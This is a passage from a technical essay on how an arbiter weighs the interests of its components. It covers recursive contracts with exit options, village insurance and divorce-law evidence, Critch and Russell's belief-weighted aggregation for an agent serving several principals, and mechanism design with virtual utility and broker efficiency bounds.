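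3. Carry the new weights μ′ = μ + γ into the next period and repeat.

In place of the Bellman equation there is now a *saddle-point* equation, which minimizes over the multipliers while it maximizes over the actions:

V(s, μ) = min over γ ≥ 0, max over a of {W(s, a) + Σ(μᵢ + γᵢ)uᵢ(s, a) − Σγᵢrᵢ(s) + βE[V(s′, μ + γ)]}.

The weights have become part of the description of where things stand, alongside the situation s.

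Marcet and Marimon mostly have a benevolent planner in mind. In the main example in their 2009 draft, the first entry of μ is the weight on the total welfare of a partnership whose members can each walk away. But that weight can apply to any payoff, and in their 1998 draft they mention a version in which a risk-neutral partner acts as the planner. If it applies to the arbiter's own payoff, the arbiter at first counts only itself, then gives weight to components as they threaten to leave. Marcet and Marimon write in the 2009 draft that all the planner can do is to "relatively upgrade those agents who are tempted to default".

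Since multipliers are never negative, a component's weight never falls relative to that of an arbiter who can't leave. If the arbiter pays the component in money and the component has diminishing returns, its pay never falls either. A component that once had a good outside option therefore keeps its good terms after that option gets worse. Spreading the pay over later years costs the arbiter less than making one large payment in the year the component threatens to leave, because the component values steady pay.

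The update keeps a running total of multipliers only when the promises are about the whole future. In some tax problems, what people do today depends only on what they expect next period, so the update is μ′ = γ and older multipliers drop out.

The method also has the same problems as static multipliers. Bloise and Siconolfi, in *A Negishi Approach to Recursive Contracts*, point out that the saddle-point equation may have no solution when the problem isn't convex. When the Pareto frontier is flat, as it was with the cake, the arbiter can't tell from the weights which choice would keep its past promises. Bloise and Siconolfi suggest tracking each party's share of welfare instead.

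### A two-period example

Suppose that an arbiter pays a component c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second and wants to minimize c₁ + c₂. The component's utility is √c₁ + √c₂, without discounting. It will join only if it expects a total of at least 1, and it will stay for the second period only if √c₂ is at least r₂. The Lagrangian is

−c₁ − c₂ + γ₁(√c₁ + √c₂ − 1) + γ₂(√c₂ − r₂).

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2√c₁ = γ₁ and 2√c₂ = γ₁ + γ₂, so the weight in each period is the sum of the γs up to and including that period.

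| r₂ | √c₁ | √c₂ | Total cost | Weight in period 1 | Weight in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

With r₂ at 0.4, the component has no reason to leave halfway, so the arbiter spreads the payments evenly and the weight stays at 1. With r₂ at 0.7, the arbiter has to pay more in the second period. It partly offsets this by paying less in the first, so the weight begins at 0.6 and rises to 1.4. The component gets a total of 1 either way, so its better outside option only changes when it is paid, and leaves the arbiter 0.08 worse off.

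An arbiter that reconsiders at the start of period 2 can't pay less than it planned if r₂ is 0.7. But if r₂ is 0.4, the component would stay for √c₂ = 0.4, so the arbiter would cut the payment from 0.25 to 0.16. The 1998 draft of *Recursive Contracts* describes this kind of inconsistency as the planner's temptation to set the accumulated weights back to zero. A component that expected this cut would demand √c₁ = 0.6 in the first period. The arbiter's total cost would then be 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, which is 0.02 more than if it could commit to its original plan.

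Suppose instead that the arbiter keeps its promise, and that in period 2 it also takes on a newcomer with the same utility function and the same outside option of 0.4. It pays the newcomer 0.16 and the old component 0.25. An observer who describes each case only by the outside option and the possible payments sees the arbiter choose differently in identical situations. The choices are consistent once the description includes the weights. In both cases the arbiter maximizes μ′√c₂ − c₂, where μ′ is the weight carried over from the previous period, raised only if the component would otherwise leave. The old component enters period 2 with a weight of 1, which is enough to keep it, while the newcomer enters with a weight of 0, which the arbiter raises to 0.8.

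The composite's choices therefore look inconsistent when judged by the situation alone, but are consistent once the weights are taken into account. Past constraints determine the weights, so an observer who knew the components' past outside options could work out the weights and predict the next choice. Treating every date as a new kind of outcome would also remove the inconsistency, but it wouldn't help predict the next choice. The composite still isn't coherent, though, because the function it maximizes changes with the weights.

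### Moving no further than necessary

Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall (1988) had found a similar rule in a model of wages. Their employer is risk-neutral and cares about profit, so it closely resembles the self-interested arbiter. Their worker dislikes risk and can quit at any date for the current market wage, while the employer can fire the worker and hire someone else at that wage. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) generalizes the model to two households that insure each other against bad harvests without a court to enforce the deal.

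They track the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, λ = v′(c₂)/u′(c₁), where household 1 has utility u and household 2 has utility v. In an efficient arrangement this equals household 1's Pareto weight relative to household 2's. Each possible state of the harvest has an interval of ratios at which both households would stay. If last year's ratio lies inside this year's interval, it doesn't change. If it lies outside, it moves to the nearest endpoint and no further. Written with multipliers, the new ratio is

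λ′ = (λ + γ₁)/(1 + γ₂),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are suitably scaled multipliers on the two households' constraints, and at most one of them is positive when the interval has any width. This is Marcet and Marimon's update expressed as a ratio. Because either household may threaten to leave, the ratio can move in both directions.

Ligon and colleagues work through a case with logarithmic utility in which each household has a 10 percent chance every period of losing half its income. If the discount factor is above 0.965, the households eventually insure each other fully and the ratio stops changing. Below 0.855, they value the future too little to insure each other at all.

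Between 0.935 and 0.965, the insurance resembles a loan. When household 1 alone has a bad year, household 2 covers part of the loss, but less than half. In later years when both incomes are normal, household 1 pays household 2, until household 2 has a bad year alone and the roles reverse. The direction of payment in a normal year therefore depends on which household last had a bad year alone. Somebody who saw only incomes and payments would see the pair favour one household in some normal years and the other household in others.

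Once a constraint binds, however, the ratio depends only on the current state, not on earlier events. In this example, it doesn't matter who owed what before the latest loss.

### Three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on households in Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, three villages in southern India that an agricultural research institute surveyed from 1975 to 1984. They used the six years with the most reliable consumption data and kept only the households present throughout, which left 34, 36 and 36 households respectively. They set each household's initial weight from its first-year consumption, applied the updating rule to actual incomes, and compared predicted with actual spending on food and clothing.

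They compared this dynamic model with three others. Under autarky, every household consumes its own income. Under full insurance, the weights never change. In a static version of limited commitment, the weights move when a constraint binds but return to their starting values as soon as the constraints allow. The table gives the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual consumption.

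| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autarky | 0.659 | 0.491 | 0.592 |
| Full insurance | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.685 |
| Static limited commitment | 0.731 | 0.590 | 0.745 |
| Dynamic limited commitment | 0.734 | 0.616 | 0.756 |

Both versions with a right to leave do better than fixed weights. The dynamic version does only slightly better than the static one, so these correlations are much stronger evidence that the weights change than that they accumulate.

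The dynamic version has a clearer advantage in explaining how consumption responds to income, but only with a second set of parameter estimates, which Ligon and colleagues chose to fit *changes* in each household's share of village consumption. With these estimates, the gap between actual and predicted consumption is almost unrelated to income. In the pooled sample, the coefficient on income is 0.001 (standard error 0.027), compared with 0.236 for the static model. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by about 12 percent as much in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara, close to the predictions, but by 28 percent as much in Aurepalle, where the prediction was 12.5 percent.

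The same estimates predict far more inequality in consumption than there was, mainly because the richer households consumed less than the model implies. The first set of estimates, chosen to fit the level of consumption, comes closer on inequality but predicts hardly any response to income. No single set of parameters could account for both the inequality and the response to income.

Ligon and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including richer households' attitudes to risk and the model's omission of savings. The omission looks serious. To leave savings out, they scaled each year's incomes down until total income equalled total consumption, and in Aurepalle recorded income was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption. A household with that much put aside might have a much better outside option than the model assumes.

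### Couples

Married couples provide a second test, because divorce is an outside option that the law can change. Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, compared a model in which spouses with their own preferences can commit to a plan for the future with one in which they can't. The equations for the first model are a special case of those for the second, so Mazzocco could test for commitment, and strongly rejected it using data from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey.

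*Yours, Mine, and Ours* (Voena 2015) uses changes in American divorce law between 1970 and 1990, when the number of states that allowed one spouse to divorce without the other's consent rose from three to thirty-five. Under mutual consent, neither spouse can demand more by threatening to leave, so the weights agreed at marriage can last. Under unilateral divorce, a spouse who would be better off divorced can renegotiate. Some states split a divorcing couple's property equally, and others gave each asset to whoever held the title, usually the husband.

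Voena looked only at couples who had married before the reforms, so the new laws couldn't have affected who married whom. According to Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research, *Divorce laws and the economic behavior of married couples*, unilateral divorce in equal-division states raised couples' net savings by about 16 percent. It also made wives about 5 percentage points less likely to work, and time-use surveys suggest they gained leisure. Where property went to whichever spouse held the title, neither savings nor wives' employment changed significantly. This is what we would expect if the weights moved, since the reform improved a wife's outside option mainly where she could expect half the property.

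The weights themselves are less certain. The summary puts the wife's initial weight at 40 percent of her husband's, while Voena's 2013 draft put it at a third. Voena had to infer the weight from savings and employment because the surveys don't record who consumes what.

Lise and Yamada (2019), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, used panel data on each spouse's own spending and use of time. In a 2014 version of the study, they found that, across couples, a wife's weight depends strongly on her earning power relative to her husband's. Within a marriage, unexpected changes in relative wages had about half as strong an effect, and the effect was statistically significant only for large changes. That fits the interval rule well, because the old weight stays inside the new interval after a small shock but not after a large one.

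A couple whose weights change may also seem inconsistent about saving and spending, even if each spouse has stable preferences. In *Consume now or later?*, a model that allows limited differences in patience between household members could rationalize the choices of 98.4 percent of the households in a short panel. This is weaker evidence than the divorce reforms, because any model has little chance of failing with only a few observations per household.

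None of these groups has a self-interested arbiter. Villagers and spouses make their arrangements with each other, and the models assume those arrangements are efficient. The evidence therefore tests whether the right to leave changes the weights, but not whether a self-interested arbiter would respond to that right as the theory predicts.

### Weights that follow predictions

Weights can also move when nobody is able to leave. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an agent that acts for several principals (the components) who disagree about how the world works. They prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal, judging each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, only if the weights shift as evidence comes in. After observations o, principal i's weight is

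wᵢ × Pᵢ(o),

where wᵢ is a fixed starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that i gave to those observations beforehand. The principal who predicted better gains influence.

In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If a robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each *expects* 0.9 × 30 = 27. This second arrangement is a bet on the cake's colour, and both prefer it to splitting the cake.

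With equal starting weights, the theorem reproduces the bet. When the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Giving Alice everything scores 27, splitting scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3.

No fixed weights can do this. If Alice's share of the total weight is above two-thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If her share is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. At exactly two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between these choices and could let the colour decide, but Bob would still expect no more than 20. If Alice's share is one-third or less, the same holds with the names exchanged.

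Smaller disagreements take longer to have an effect. Suppose there is a series of cakes, and Alice gives each one a 60 percent chance of being red while Bob gives each a 40 percent chance. One red cake raises Alice's share of the weight only to 0.6, so the robot splits that cake. A second red cake raises her share to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, so the robot gives her all of the second cake.

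When the principals agree about the probabilities, their weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies. When they disagree, Critch and Russell satisfy the Pareto condition by letting the weights change. Their proof treats the composite as one agent that is unsure whether Alice's or Bob's theory of the world is true, and that wants what Alice wants if hers is true and what Bob wants if his is. The weights are this agent's probabilities for the two theories, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The composite is therefore a single expected-utility maximizer, but its goals are tied to its beliefs, and neither Alice nor Bob would accept the combination as their own.

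Critch and Russell's robot has no stake in the outcome, but the weights also shift when the arbiter has one. Suppose the warehouse broker must pay the bakery an amount c that can depend on next summer's weather. The bakery's utility is √c, and it will take part only if it expects a utility of at least 0.5. The broker thinks a wet summer has a 50 percent chance, and the bakery thinks 80 percent. Once the weather is known, the broker should give the bakery a weight of λ × (the bakery's probability)/(the broker's probability), where λ is the multiplier on the bakery's participation constraint. This weight is four times as high after a wet summer as after a dry one. The best contract pays about 0.35 after a wet summer and 0.02 after a dry one. The broker expects this to cost 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a fixed payment, so it gains from the disagreement.

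The right to leave adds to the weight of a component that could do better elsewhere, even if all the components agree about the future. Disagreement about the future multiplies the weight of a component that predicted well, even if its outside option is terrible. The two mechanisms need opposite conditions, because a bet is worth making only if the loser will honor it rather than leave. Critch and Russell note that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled.

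If Bob can leave for an outside option worth 10 when he sees a red cake, the robot can no longer give Alice the whole cake. The best it can do is toss a coin between giving her all of it and splitting it. Bob then expects 10 and Alice 25. Bob's weight had fallen to 0.1, and adding a multiplier of 0.35 raises it to 0.45. If Alice has the same right when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 at the outset. This is still better than always splitting, but the right to leave halves their gain from the bet.

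### The arbiter's own promises

All of this assumes that the arbiter keeps its word. In the two-period example it could save 0.09 by cutting the second payment, and an arbiter with no further business to lose would take the money. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2008), in *Political Economy of Mechanisms*, study what happens when the arbiter is a ruler who can't commit. Citizens work and produce output Y, the ruler decides what to do with it, and the citizens can then vote the ruler out. A ruler who means to be thrown out anyway might as well take everything. Honesty therefore requires

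v(xₜ) + δv(xₜ₊₁) + δ²v(xₜ₊₂) + … ≥ v(Yₜ),

where xₜ is the ruler's income at date t, v is its utility function and δ is its discount factor. This works like a participation constraint for the arbiter. The citizens choose the arrangement that is best for them, subject to this constraint.

The constraint discourages production, because more output means more to steal. Suppose v(x) = x, δ is 0.9 and the ruler's income is the same every year. The ruler must then receive at least a tenth of output. The citizens lose a tenth of anything extra they produce, so they work less, as they would under a 10 percent tax. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the ruler's income must stay constant while it is in office, this kind of distortion never disappears.

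The citizens can do better by making the ruler's rewards depend on its record. A promise of income far in the future helps to keep the ruler honest at every date before then, so it pays to put the rewards late. Let m be the ruler's weight, meaning the welfare that the citizens give up for each extra unit of utility they promise it. In the version of the model without capital, the first-order conditions give

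m′ = (δ/β)(m + ψ),

where β is the citizens' discount factor and ψ is the multiplier on the ruler's constraint. If δ = β, this is μ′ = μ + γ again, this time for the arbiter. The ruler's weight rises whenever the constraint binds, until the ruler has so much to lose that the constraint stops binding. It still collects its income, but extra output no longer requires extra payments, and the implicit tax on work disappears.

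The distortions vanish in the long run if the ruler is at least as patient as the citizens (δ ≥ β) and the economy can give the ruler enough income to keep it honest. The result is similar with capital, except that the ruler's rewards needn't rise steadily. In the long run, output and its division between the ruler and the citizens settle at constant levels. But the citizens in this model are identical, so we can't infer from it whether the weights among components with different goals would settle too.

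If the ruler is less patient than the citizens, the factor δ/β is below 1 and reduces the ruler's weight every period. If δ is 0.9 and β is 0.95, for example, ψ must stay at about 5.6 percent of m to hold m steady, so the constraint never stops binding and the distortions are permanent. Acemoglu and colleagues think this case may be common, because politicians often are, or act, more short-sighted than the people they govern.

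## What changes when components have private information

So far the arbiter has known the components' utilities. With side payments, the warehouse broker knew that paying the bakery 2 was enough to make it accept malt. If the bakery alone knows what malt is worth to it, it can claim that malt is worth nothing and ask for 4, the full value of its outside option. The broker then has to rely on the owners' reports and give them an incentive to report honestly.

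A component's *type* is what it privately knows about its own utilities. An *incentive constraint* requires that a component do no better by posing as another type than by reporting its own. (When actions are hidden, a similar constraint requires that the component do no better by shirking.) The arbiter must now satisfy these constraints as well as the participation constraints.

### Honest reports

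In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) uses the sale of a single object as an example. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each party knows only its own value. We call the $0 seller and the $100 buyer *eager*, and the other two types *reluctant*. Trade can benefit both parties unless both are reluctant.

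Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and recommends a price halfway between them whenever the buyer's is higher. An eager seller will lie about its value. If it is honest, it gets $10 from a reluctant buyer and $50 from an eager one, so it expects $30. If it claims a value of $80, it sells only to the eager buyer, but at $90, so it expects $45.

The mediator can discourage this by sometimes refusing to let an eager party trade with a reluctant one. Suppose they trade with probability q, at a price that gives the eager party a profit of $20 and the reluctant party nothing. Two eager parties always trade at $50. An eager seller expects a profit of ½ × 20q + ½ × 50 if it is honest and ½ × 80q if it lies, so q can be at most 5/6 if lying is not to be more profitable. The mediator therefore has to refuse at least one in six of these trades, losing a gain of $20 each time.

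The *revelation principle* implies that no procedure, even one with several rounds of haggling, can avoid these refusals. An equilibrium of a procedure is a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. Given any such equilibrium, a mediator could instead ask the parties for their types, work out what those types would have done in it, including any lies, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by using another type's strategy in the original procedure, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

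For example, the halfway-price plan has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. The object then sells for $90 if the buyer's value is $100, and otherwise doesn't sell. A mediator who ignores the seller's report and follows this rule openly gets the same result from honest reports.

The critic who told Ngo that incentive compatibility is too easy to achieve was therefore right. But the revelation principle also means that the incentive constraints limit what rational components can achieve under *any* procedure.

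The outside options matter here too. Myerson points out that if the party whose value is $20 or $100 owned the object at the start, the mediator could propose a price of $50, and the object would always end up with whoever valued it more.

### Virtual utility

We can now add an incentive constraint to the arbiter's problem. Suppose that a component is of type t with probability pₜ and of type s with probability pₛ. The arbiter chooses an outcome xₜ for a component that reports t and xₛ for one that reports s. Suppose also that t is tempted to pose as s, but not the reverse. If α is the multiplier on the constraint that t must not gain by this, the Lagrangian is

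pₜW(xₜ) + pₛW(xₛ) + λₜ(uₜ(xₜ) − rₜ) + λₛ(uₛ(xₛ) − rₛ) + α(uₜ(xₜ) − uₜ(xₛ)).

Collecting the terms for each outcome and dividing by its probability shows what the arbiter maximizes for each type:

- for type t, W(xₜ) + (λₜ + α)uₜ(xₜ)/pₜ;
- for type s, W(xₛ) + (λₛuₛ(xₛ) − αuₜ(xₛ))/pₛ.

The term after W is the component's *virtual utility*. The incentive multiplier only adds weight to a utility already in the sum for type t, but for type s it subtracts what s's outcome would be worth to t. The arbiter therefore makes s's outcome less attractive to t, even if this also makes it worse for s.

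Suppose a profit-maximizing broker takes the mediator's place. A buyer who gets the object with probability q and pays m has a utility of 100q − m if it is eager and 20q − m if it is reluctant. An eager buyer can always pose as a reluctant one, so its own participation constraint has a multiplier of zero. Because payments are linear, α is then ½ and the multiplier on the reluctant buyer's participation is 1. The reluctant buyer's virtual utility is

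2(20q − m) − (100q − m) = −60q − m.

The reluctant buyer would pay up to $20 for the object, but the broker assigns this buyer a virtual value of −$60, because selling to reluctant buyers at $20 would let eager buyers pay $20 too, and the broker would lose $80 on each of them. By the same reasoning, the reluctant seller's virtual cost is $80 + $80 = $160. The eager types' values don't change. The table shows the virtual gains from trade, which are the buyer's virtual value minus the seller's virtual cost.

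| | Reluctant buyer (−60) | Eager buyer (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant seller (160) | −220 | −60 |
| Eager seller (0) | −60 | 100 |

The broker therefore allows a trade only when both parties are eager. It charges the buyer $100 and pays the seller nothing, for an expected profit of $25, since this case happens a quarter of the time. If it carried out all three kinds of beneficial trade, it would expect (100 − 60 − 60)/4, a loss of $5. If it let an eager party and a reluctant one trade with probability q, it would break even when 100 − 120q = 0, so q = 5/6, as before.

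Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* shows that this way of choosing is general. A mechanism is incentive-efficient if no other incentive-compatible mechanism would be better for every type of every party. Once the types are known, such a mechanism always picks an outcome with the highest total virtual utility. In one example, a seller's stock is of either good or bad quality, and the seller would accept as little as $40 a unit for good stock. The mechanism treats this price as $50, because sellers of bad stock are tempted to pose as sellers of good stock. It lets the bad type sell everything at $30, but the good type only a third of its stock at $50. The bad type has no reason to lie, because it makes $10 either way.

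A version with hidden actions shows how much virtual utilities can differ from real ones. A mediator privately recommends an action to each of two players, who then choose their own actions. The mediator picks each of three outcomes with probability 1/3.

| Outcome | Real utilities | Real total | Virtual utilities | Virtual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours player 1 | 5, 1 | 6 | 5, 1.67 | 6.67 |
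| Even | 4, 4 | 8 | 3.33, 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Favours player 2 | 1, 5 | 6 | 1.67, 5 | 6.67 |

An arbiter that weighted the players equally would always prefer the even outcome. But if it recommended that outcome every time, each player would know what the other had been told to do and could get 5 by disobeying. The random plan keeps them uncertain enough to obey, and each expects 3.33. No fixed weights on the real utilities make all three outcomes equally good. The first outcome ties with the even one only if player 1 has three times player 2's weight, and the last ties with it only if the reverse is true. The three outcomes have equal total virtual utility, so the arbiter can randomize among them, and the incentive constraints determine the probabilities.

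Incentive multipliers therefore differ from ordinary Pareto weights. A participation multiplier changes how much a component's utility counts, while an incentive multiplier can also change which utility the arbiter counts for that component. An incentive multiplier can make the arbiter treat the object as a burden to the reluctant buyer, which no positive weight on the buyer's actual utility could do.

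### The self-interested broker

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) applies the same method to a buyer and seller whose values can lie anywhere in a range. In its main example, the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The broker knows these distributions but not the actual values. It can pay or receive money, but can't own the object.

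Suppose the broker sells slightly more often to buyers with value v. It can charge them v for each extra sale. But the share 1 − v of buyers with higher values could pose as them, so the broker must leave those buyers slightly more surplus too. The buyer's virtual value is therefore v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. Similarly, the share c of sellers with values below c could pose as a seller with value c, so the broker must pay them more too, and the virtual cost of buying from that seller is c + c = 2c.

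If the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest gain nothing, the broker's expected profit is the sum of 2v − 1 − 2c over all trades, weighted by their probabilities. Let G be the expected gains from trade, meaning the expected value of v − c when trade occurs and zero otherwise, and let P be the probability of trade. Then

profit = 2G − P.

The broker therefore breaks even only if the average gain per trade, G/P, is at least 1/2. If every beneficial trade went ahead, the average would be 1/3, so the broker would lose money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the general result. If the two ranges of values overlap and every value in them is possible, no procedure that both parties would join can carry out every beneficial trade without an outside subsidy.

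A broker that wants only profit should trade when 2v − 1 is at least 2c, or when v − c is at least 1/2. An arbiter that wants the largest gains it can achieve without a subsidy maximizes G + λ(2G − P). It trades when

v − c ≥ λ/(1 + 2λ).

At λ = 1/2, the required gap is 1/4 and the profit is zero. As λ rises, profit matters more and the gap approaches the selfish broker's 1/2. For any required gap g, the probability of trade is (1 − g)²/2 and the expected gains are 1/6 − g²/2 + g³/3.

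| Arbiter's rule | Required gap | Probability of trade | Expected gains | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make every beneficial trade | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Maximize gains without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 0 |
| Maximize profit | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

The parties can achieve the middle row without an arbiter. In a bargaining game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied earlier, the buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. Both shade their prices, and they trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4.

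The profit-maximizing broker can carry out its own rule by charging the buyer c + ½ and paying the seller v − ½. Each party's price depends only on the other's report, so neither can get a better price by lying. The broker keeps half the expected gains, and the buyer and seller get a quarter each.

Three-quarters of the trades that would benefit both the buyer and the seller don't take place. Suppose that v is 0.6 and c is 0.2. The gap is 0.4, so the broker refuses, and all three parties get nothing. If the buyer paid 0.45 and the seller received 0.35, each would gain 0.15 and the broker would gain 0.1. When the broker let the warehouse, its choice was on the Pareto frontier if the broker counted as a party. This refusal is off the frontier even if the broker counts, so it doesn't maximize any positively weighted sum of the three parties' actual utilities.

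### The same values and a different decision

Now suppose the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.2. The gap is 0.7, so the broker lets them trade. The buyer pays 0.7, the seller receives 0.4 and the broker keeps 0.3.

Suppose instead that the broker thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The buyer's virtual value is then v − (2 − v) = 2v − 2, so the broker trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1. The actual values are still 0.9 and 0.2, a gap of only 0.7, so the broker refuses the trade.

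In the narrower range, only 10 percent of possible buyers value the object at more than 0.9, so the broker loses little on other buyers by serving this one. In the wider range, 55 percent do. This buyer's virtual value falls from 0.8 to −0.2, while the seller's virtual cost stays at 0.4. The parties' values, their outside options and the broker's goal are the same in both cases. Only the broker's belief about the other buyers it might have faced has changed, but someone who knew just the unchanged facts and the two decisions would think that the composite no longer preferred to make this trade.

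Even small differences in these beliefs can matter. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, every beneficial trade takes place. But if there is even a small chance of values throughout the ranges from 1 to 4 for the seller and 0 to 3 for the buyer, no procedure can achieve every beneficial trade without a subsidy.

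There is a good case for calling the broker coherent, because it chooses a plan for all the reports it might receive and always ranks plans by expected profit. With the wider range of buyers, requiring a gap of 1 earns the broker 1/6 on average, while its old gap of 1/2 would earn only 1/24. It therefore changes its plan, as any expected-utility maximizer may do when its beliefs change. Myerson likewise judges the efficiency of the whole rule rather than of each outcome, since a rule that sometimes prevents a good trade may be the best one available.

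However, beliefs usually affect a choice because the agent is uncertain about something relevant. After two honest reports, the broker knows that the values are 0.9 and 0.2. The possibility that the buyer's value was 1.5 no longer affects what anyone would get from this trade. The broker would gain by charging 0.7 and paying 0.4, as it did before. It refuses because if it made such exceptions, a buyer with a value of 1.5 would claim a value of 0.9. The plan works only if the broker can commit to it, much as the arbiter had to be able to commit to its promises of later payments.

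If the broker can commit, the refusal is best understood as part of a coherent plan that the observer sees one case at a time. The composite maximizes a single function over plans, the broker's expected profit, but no fixed function of who gets the object and who pays what explains its decisions in individual cases. Total virtual utility does explain them, but it depends on the broker's beliefs and changes when they do.

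### How much of the gains survive

In the example with values between 0 and 1, the selfish broker preserves half of the possible gains from trade. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) proves that when values are uniformly distributed, a profit-maximizing broker preserves at least half, whatever the two ranges are.

For other distributions, the surviving share can be arbitrarily close to zero, even if the buyer's and seller's values have the same distribution or the broker knows one of the two values. The proof uses a distribution in which high values become rare at just the rate that makes the buyer's virtual value zero.

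Suppose everyone knows that the seller's value is 1 and that the buyer's value exceeds x with probability 1/x, up to a maximum of 1,000. At a price of p, the broker's expected profit is (p − 1)/p, which rises with p, so the broker charges 1,000 and makes a sale one time in a thousand. The expected gains from trade are about 1, whereas making every beneficial trade would produce the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. The broker preserves about 14 percent of the possible gains. If the maximum is a million, it preserves about 7 percent.

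Private information alone doesn't cause losses this large. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin et al., 2026) proves that the best mechanism that needs no subsidy on average and has no profit-seeking broker always preserves at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had established only that the guaranteed share was between 0.317 and 0.736. Under a benevolent arbiter, the need for honest reports can therefore eliminate up to half the gains, while a selfish arbiter may destroy nearly all of them.

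The selfish broker does less damage if it has to use simple prices and the distributions of the traders' values meet certain conditions. Suppose the broker posts one price for the buyer and another for the seller, and they trade if both accept. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the broker's most profitable prices preserve at least 1/36 of the gains from trade if the buyer's and seller's values have the same distribution and it has a monotone hazard rate, a standard condition that excludes very heavy tails. The 1/36 is a guaranteed minimum, not an estimate of the typical result.

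They also studied a broker who knows only one past value from each side and offers the higher one to the buyer and the lower one to the seller. When the buyer's and seller's values have the same distribution, this preserves at least 1/12 of the gains from trade. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) raised the guarantee to 7/24 and showed that this rule can't guarantee more. Without a broker's margin, posting a single past value as the price to both sides preserves half of the gains.

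A less informed broker is better for the traders only in the worst cases. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, the one-sample rule produces gains of 1/20, compared with 1/12 from the fully informed broker. The broker also earns less profit under this rule, 1/60 instead of 1/24. The worst-case result assumes that the broker uses the one-sample rule, but a profit-seeking broker might have a reason to use another.

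### One mind as a principal and its parts

Economists have applied the same tools to a single person. Brocas and Carrillo (2014) survey their own research in *Dual-process theories of decision-making* and write that the brain's modularity challenges the common view of a single coherent self. Their models treat one part of the brain as the arbiter, or *principal*, and other parts as components that have information the principal lacks.

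Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, model a conflict between a forward-looking system and a myopic one. In slides on an early version, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) describe a person who works and consumes in two periods. In period t, the myopic system wants to maximize

θₜu(cₜ) − nₜ,

where cₜ is consumption, nₜ is labour and θₜ is how much it values consumption at the time. The principal maximizes the sum of this expression over both periods, but it can't observe θₜ. It has no selfish goal like the broker's commission, and there is no participation constraint.

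If the principal could see θ₁, it would have the person work as much as possible in the first period, because savings earn interest. It would allow more consumption when θ₁ was high, without changing how much the person worked. This plan fails when the principal can't see θ₁, because the myopic system would always claim a high value in order to consume more. The principal therefore makes extra consumption conditional on extra work, which the myopic system will accept only if it really values the consumption. A working-paper version by Brocas and Carrillo gives the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". The principal imposes no restrictions beyond the budget in the second period, because there is no later period to disagree about.

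This could explain why people reward themselves for work in ways that make little sense for someone managing a lifetime budget. The model also produces impatience that decreases over time, which Brocas and Carrillo don't assume. When the conflict is instead about *incentive salience*, where the urge to pursue a reward can differ from its enjoyment, the best rule is a cap on consumption. In the 2005 slides, Brocas and Carrillo cite neuroscience as evidence for the conflict between the systems and for limited access to information within the brain. But they say they have no evidence yet for the hierarchy, or for the assumption that the myopic system is the one with private information.

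*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a person doing several tasks at once. A central executive system divides a limited supply of processing resources among three systems, each of which cares only about its own task. The central system maximizes the weighted sum of their performances. It knows how much the basic motor task needs, but not how much the two cognitive tasks need. It can't charge for resources, so a system would always exaggerate its needs if that got it more.

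The central system does best by capping what each cognitive system receives. A system's cap can't depend on its own request, but it falls as the other's request rises, down to a guaranteed minimum. A system gets more than its minimum only if the other uses less than its own minimum. The brain could do this without explicit reports by letting each system draw resources until it has enough or reaches its cap.

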